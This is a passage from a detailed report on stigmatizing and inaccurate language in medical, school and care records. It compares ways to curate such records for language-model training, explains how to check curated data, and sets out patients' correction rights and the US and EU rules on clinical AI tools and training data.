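For hospital notes, a label could read "This note doubts the patient without giving a reason". The model would learn to associate such wording with the label, and the hospital would then prompt it for notes with a neutral label. But labelling depends on a detector just as removal does, so any stigmatizing language the detector missed would be labelled neutral. A single label for the whole note would also be too coarse, because most of a stigmatizing note is ordinary medical text.

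*Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web text so that it explained the risks, producing over 100 billion tokens. A model could similarly rewrite a clinical note to state that the clinician doubted the patient's pain score and gave no reason. This would preserve the doubt without presenting it as justified, but the model might invent a motive for the clinician.

### One note under each option

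The invented note from the beginning shows the differences:

> 52-year-old woman, wheelchair-bound with MS. Claims back pain is 9/10 and insists ibuprofen "does nothing". Noncompliant with physiotherapy, missed two of last four sessions. Refuses to go back until we treat the pain.

| Option | What the model trains on | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the note | Nothing | Loses her illness, pain and treatment |
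| Delete terms on Liu's list | 52-year-old woman, wheelchair-bound with MS. Claims back pain is 9/10 and insists ibuprofen "does nothing". With physiotherapy, missed two of last four sessions. To go back until we treat the pain. | Keeps the doubt and loses the refusal |
| Apply MedStiLE's rules | 52-year-old woman, wheelchair-bound with MS. Back pain is 9/10 and ibuprofen "does nothing". Does not want to go back until we treat the pain. | Loses the physiotherapy, so "go back" makes no sense |
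| Rewrite from the facts | 52-year-old woman with MS, uses a wheelchair. Reports back pain of 9/10, no relief from ibuprofen. Attended two of last four physiotherapy sessions. Declines to go back until we treat the pain. | Needs a careful rewriter |
| Add a swapped copy | The original note and a copy about a 52-year-old man | Repeats the language |
| Lower the weights | The original note, with "claims", "insists", "noncompliant" and "refuses" counting for less | The model still reads the words as context |
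| Add a label | "This note doubts and blames the patient", then the original note | Depends on the label being right |

Rewriting from the facts works best here because the record includes the number of sessions she missed. Without that number, labelling the language would be more honest than rewriting it. None of the options would help if the number were wrong.

### Checking a curated dataset

A developer should first have people read a random sample of the passages the program left unchanged, as well as those it changed. If reviewers find no stigmatizing language in 300 unchanged passages, the true rate is probably below 1%. To make the same claim about disabled women, they would need 300 unchanged passages about disabled women. The home healthcare project is a good model for choosing reviewers. Two nurses, a social worker and a patient will each label the notes independently, with a target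 kappa above 0.8. For records about disabled people, the reviewers should include disabled people.

Reviewers should also compare the facts in the original and the rewrite. A program can flag changes to numbers, doses, dates and words such as "not", but people need to check whether the rewrite states a patient's claim as fact or leaves out a reason. The pharmacists who checked GPT-4's rewrites often noticed different problems, so each passage needs more than one reviewer.

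The developer should then count how much text curation removed or changed for each group of patients. Diagnosis codes can identify many disabled patients, even if the notes never use the word "disabled". If curation removes 2% of the text about most patients and 10% of the text about people with schizophrenia, the model may become less useful for the second group.

A developer can test whether the judgment remains in the edited notes by training a program to guess, from those notes alone, which ones originally contained stigmatizing language. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the program does no better than chance, though a stronger model might. A high AUC would mean that the notes still contain clues. These may be legitimate, such as a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, so someone would have to check which words the program relies on.

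The most informative check is to train several copies of a small model on the original notes, several on the curated notes, and several on notes with the same amount of text removed at random. Training several copies shows how much results vary by chance, and the random removals show whether the choice of text mattered. The developer can then compare the models on medical tasks and on tests that swap the patient's identity or the note's wording.

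Tests of models trained on curated records should also include writing tasks. When Ahsan and Wallace asked a small Gemma 2 model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the invented patients were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off an internal feature linked to Black patients reduced it to 46%. Switching off such features did little in more realistic tasks, so a model that does well at inventing patients still needs testing on real notes.

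## Correcting records at their source

A hospital could rewrite every harsh word in its notes before training a model and still leave in "walks independently", written about a woman who uses a wheelchair. She and the staff who have met her know that it is false, but a developer with a million edited notes doesn't. Corrections like this have to come from the people who write records or the people described in them. The law can also put some pressure on whoever builds or buys the model.

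### Better writing

Sometimes only the writer knows what a sentence was meant to say. CHCS, an American health policy organisation, gives the example of a note in which the writer states that a woman reports 24 hours of pain but doesn't appear to be in pain now. This could mean that the pain has stopped, that she exaggerated it, or that the writer never believed her. An editor reading the note years later can't tell which, but the writer could have made it clear at the time, for instance by adding "it stopped an hour ago".

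*Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* offers clinicians ten recommendations, drawn from group discussions with eight patients and 19 doctors. Many are about tone, but two would also make notes more accurate. One is to check a patient's history with the patient before recording it, which might have caught the error "walks independently". The other is to make sure the note matches what the clinician said during the visit. The paper also recommends that clinicians write their opinions in the first person, so that later readers can tell whose they are.

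Some of the advice on wording is less convincing. The participants suggested "did not tolerate" as neutral and advised against "refuses", but the two can describe different events, as with the oxygen mask. They also advised against "endorses", which Scroggins and colleagues list as preferred wording. The recommendation to put the person before the condition conflicts with the recommendation to describe patients as they want to be described when an autistic woman prefers "autistic person". The patients' own suggestion, to record facts, avoids most of these problems. For example, a clinician would write that a man can't take his insulin on most days because he has nowhere to refrigerate it at work.

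The researchers' medical school now teaches the guidelines to first-year students and grades their notes against them. The study did not measure whether this changes what the students write. Hulchafo and colleagues point out that hospitals have run many courses on racism and bias, but few have been evaluated for their effect on notes.

Changing a template may achieve more than a training course, because one edit affects every note written from it. New York's public hospitals, which Gogia and colleagues studied, are testing this in templates and screening forms for drug and alcohol problems. One change replaces "substance abuse" with "substance misuse", which still contains a judgment. The results should at least show how much of the stigmatizing language comes from forms and how much from the people who fill them in.

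Software could also warn clinicians as they write. A nurse who has just typed "noncompliant" can still specify which doses the patient missed and why. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* is the protocol for ENGAGE, a planned system that would find and replace such terms in home nursing notes. It has no results yet. Haldar and colleagues stress that detectors should be used to make clinicians more aware of bias, not to monitor or punish them.

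False alarms would limit clinicians' tolerance for alerts. If a detector had 93% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and 2.5% of a hospital's notes contained stigmatizing language, a clinician who writes 20 notes a day would get about one alert a day, and more than half of the alerts would be wrong. Clinicians might tolerate that, but they would not tolerate alerts based on the word list from the Irvine study of AI drafts, which matched 24% of the sections that clinicians signed.

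A program that compares notes could also alert the nurse when a new note contradicts an earlier one, such as one from last month that mentions a wheelchair. The nurse could then ask the patient before signing, which isn't possible when a program cleans old records.

Some descriptions are inaccurate for financial reasons that staff training won't remove. In the German interview study *Psychiatrists’ perceptions of conditions and consequences*, one psychiatrist said that insurers and senior doctors encouraged staff to make patients "look much worse" on paper, because otherwise the insurer might review the case and withdraw payment. Disabled people may face a similar problem when their support depends on how severe their difficulties sound.

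### Notes that patients can read

Since April 5, 2021, US rules under the 21st Century Cures Act have required clinicians, with few exceptions, to share their notes with patients electronically, a practice known as open notes. According to *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider’s documentation change?*, more than 250 organisations had already adopted it voluntarily by December 2020, and more than 54 million patients had access.

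The best measurement of how open notes change wording comes from Germany. Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care*, compared 453 notes from before three psychiatric clinics opened their notes with 423 from afterward. The notes were by ten clinicians and about the same 97 patients. Two raters scored 16 features of the language from 1 (not present) to 3 (present). These are the average scores for six of them:

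| Language in the notes | Before | After | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning | 1.60 | 1.21 | Yes |
| Stigmatizing | 1.32 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Controlling | 1.94 | 1.69 | Yes |
| Includes more than one point of view | 1.13 | 1.34 | Yes |
| Appreciative | 1.58 | 1.57 | No |
| Focused on deficits | 2.40 | 2.31 | No |

The fall in demeaning language was one of the largest changes in the study, but the "after" notes came from a separate website for patients. Clinicians still wrote their usual notes in the clinic's internal system, then copied or adapted them for the website. One psychologist said they would emphasize risks more when writing for colleagues. The internal notes, which a hospital would probably use to train a model, may therefore have kept their old tone. The study shows that clinicians can write more respectfully for patients, but it is weaker evidence that open notes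 improve the main record. Clinicians in the United States generally write one note for both patients and colleagues, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

Respectful notes can also be incomplete. Three of the ten clinicians said they deliberately kept some information from patients, such as concerns about suicide or the future course of treatment. All ten said open notes took more time, and one estimated up to five extra minutes per patient.

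The patients all had severe mental illnesses, so this is one of the few studies to measure wording about a group that includes many disabled people. But the researchers excluded anyone who was suicidal, psychotic or severely cognitively impaired at the time. Notes about these patients may contain the most disbelief, and these patients may find it hardest to get those notes corrected.

### Asking for an amendment

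Several laws let people who find a false statement in their records ask for a correction. American patients can ask for their health records to be amended under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law. FERPA, the federal law on education records, gives parents a similar right, which passes to the student at 18 or when they start college. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask any organisation to correct data about them, and the UK has kept nearly the same rule.

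| | HIPAA | FERPA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Inaccurate or incomplete | Inaccurate, misleading or a violation of privacy | Inaccurate or incomplete |
| Time to respond | 60 days, with one extension of 30 | A reasonable time | One month, with an extension of up to two |
| After a refusal | The patient can add a statement of disagreement | The family can have a hearing, then add a statement | The person can complain to a regulator or go to court |

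An amendment often adds to the old text without deleting it. Under HIPAA, a hospital that accepts a request must at least identify the affected entries and attach or link the correction. An incorrect statement such as "walks independently" can stay where it was. This is reasonable because a record should show what staff believed when they made a decision. But if clinicians have copied the statement into other notes, the hospital has to find those too, or the next reader may see only an uncorrected copy.

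If a hospital refuses to correct a record, it must give its reason in writing. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, and the hospital can write a rebuttal. The hospital must link these to the disputed entry and include them, or an accurate summary, whenever it later discloses that entry. A school that still refuses after a hearing must keep the family's statement with the disputed passage for as long as it keeps the passage.

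These rights work better for false statements than for stigmatizing ones. If the woman with MS attended all four physiotherapy sessions and the clinic's list is wrong, she can point to the therapist's notes, and the hospital has little reason to refuse a correction. If she objects to "claims back pain is 9/10", the hospital may answer that the note accurately records what she said and what the doctor thought. FERPA's wording is more helpful here, because a parent could argue that "refuses to make eye contact" is misleading about an autistic boy even though he did look away. A school doesn't have to accept that argument, and FERPA doesn't let parents challenge the substance of a grade or a disciplinary decision.

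Opinions are also hard to correct under the GDPR. The UK's data protection regulator advises that an opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person it describes disagrees with it, but the record must make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. A care leaver who finds the word "manipulative" in her file might get the council to add that this was one social worker's view. She could also ask to add her own account, since the GDPR lets people complete a record with a supplementary statement.

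Few people may have the energy to get their records corrected. A patient in the guidelines study had put correcting the record on a to-do list for appointments and said it "takes a lot of time and a lot of effort". The researchers also note that people with low incomes, limited education or poor English use online records less. If only some patients ask for corrections, the records become more accurate for them than for others. Suppose 2% of statements about each of two groups are false, and one group gets half of its errors corrected while the other gets a tenth. The error rates would then be 1% and 1.8%, and a model trained on the corrected records would learn from a difference that the corrections created.

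US anti-discrimination regulations, published online in the eCFR, require health organisations that receive federal money to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others. Their websites and apps must also be accessible, unless this would be an undue burden or fundamentally change the service. If a blind patient's screen reader couldn't read a portal, she would lose an easy way to find errors in her records.

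### Whether a correction reaches a model

A correction helps soonest when a model reads the record as input. If a hospital attaches a correction to a note, a summary produced the next day can reflect it, provided the software passes the correction to the model along with the note. Otherwise, the summary will repeat the error.

Changing a record does not affect a model that has already trained on it unless the model is retrained. Lang1's training notes, for example, end in 2023, so an amendment made in 2026 could affect only a later version. Even then, the developer would have to take a new copy of the records and include the amendments, which may be stored in a separate part of the system.

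De-identified collections are even harder to correct, because HIPAA's amendment right covers information that identifies the patient and doesn't extend to copies with the identifying details properly removed. A patient who corrects a record in Boston has no comparable right to have the MIMIC copy changed, and a researcher who has downloaded MIMIC isn't supposed to work out which notes are that patient's.

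HIPAA requires a hospital that accepts an amendment to make reasonable efforts to tell others who have the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. The GDPR has a similar duty to tell recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A company that holds identifiable records for training could therefore learn about a correction, but it would not necessarily have to retrain its model. European regulators assess case by case whether a trained model contains personal data, so the right to rectification may not apply to the model at all.

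Retraining a model after one correction would not detectably change most of the associations it learns between groups and descriptions. Lang1 was trained on about 180 million notes, so a patient with 30 of them would account for one note in six million. Correcting her record matters greatly to her own care, but to change what a model learns about women or wheelchair users, a hospital would have to correct the same kind of error in many records.

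If a patient's objection and the hospital's rebuttal are appended to a record that contains "noncompliant", a model may also learn to treat the dispute as a sign of a difficult patient. The child welfare model that Field and colleagues tested seems to have made a similar mistake by treating the existence of notes as a sign of risk. A developer could instead use the objection to label a passage as one that the person it describes considers wrong, which is information no detector can supply.

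### US duties on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Its regulations apply this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI systems that help with clinical decisions. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not prescribe which steps to take, according to a letter from HHS, the US health department.

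These duties still applied in late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the regulations that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, but the other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The rule only partly covers stigmatizing language. A model that reads whole notes will often receive the patient's sex, age and disabilities, so a hospital has reason to check it. But the duty to look for risky tools depends on whether a tool's inputs "measure" these characteristics, and the phrase "poor historian" doesn't measure disability, even if clinicians write it more often about people who have had a stroke. The general ban would still apply if the tool discriminated, but someone would first have to discover that it did. A tool that only drafts notes also may not count as decision support.

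Hospitals are about to lose one source of information for such checks. Since January 2025, certified record software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including the data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these disclosures and explains that they end under HTI-5, a new rule from ONC, the federal office that certifies record software. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) also reports the end of these "model cards". According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule reduces burdens on developers and supports innovation. It takes effect in late December 2026, with some parts following on January 1.

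The loss is limited. A statement that a tool was trained on one hospital's notes wouldn't show how those notes described disabled women, but it would help a buyer decide what to ask and whether to test how the tool responds to wording. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though a small clinic may have little power to insist.

The HTI-5 final rule does not change patients' access to their notes for now. That access depends on rules against "information blocking", and ONC has delayed its decisions on those rules, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

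### The data rules of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates training data more directly. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists data quality among the duties for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to discrimination, and take measures against those biases.

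A false statement that a patient "walks independently" would count as an error under this rule, even if the wording is polite. Writing "claims" more often about one group could count as a bias. But the law doesn't specify how a developer should find an error that only the patient knows about, and a developer could argue that nobody could find one, so the duty to remove errors "to the best extent possible" doesn't cover it.

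These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The listed uses include emergency triage, decisions on public benefits and some assessments of pupils. Many medical devices fall under the later date, but an AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall under neither.

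One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which are supposed to set out how developers can comply. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The others were still in development, so developers had no official standard for checking training data for errors or bias.

The Omnibus also made some of this checking easier. To check whether records describe disabled people differently, a developer has to know who is disabled, but the GDPR restricts the use of health data. The amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Comparing women and men was already simpler, because the GDPR doesn't class a person's sex as specially protected data.

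Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025, including publishing a summary of the content they used for training. The summary may show what kinds of sources a company used, but probably not whether those sources included a leaked case file, let alone how the file described someone.

### Who decides what counts

People described in records have begun to help define stigmatizing language, mostly as advisers. Five of the eight patients in the guidelines study were women, and one of the researchers has physical and cognitive disabilities. ENGAGE researchers plan to interview patients and nurses about terms to avoid before training a detector. The care-experienced adults in the MIRRA project worked on care records and access to them, not on training data. None of these projects let disabled women or care leavers decide which passages a developer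 removes or labels.

Haldar and colleagues go further, proposing that researchers find out where communities disagree about wording, adapt detectors accordingly, and state whose views shaped the work. The proposal is untested and would be difficult to carry out. Panel members would have to read other people's records, which raises privacy problems even after de-identification. They would also disagree. If six of ten autistic reviewers preferred "autistic person" and four preferred "person with autism", a majority vote would give a developer a single rule that overrode the four. It would be more accurate to keep all ten labels and leave both phrases unchanged.

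A developer can also treat the training copy separately from the original file. A care leaver may want the word "manipulative" to stay in her file, as evidence of how staff treated her when she was a child, but not want a model to learn from it. The council could keep the page in her file and leave it out of the training data, but it would have to ask her first.
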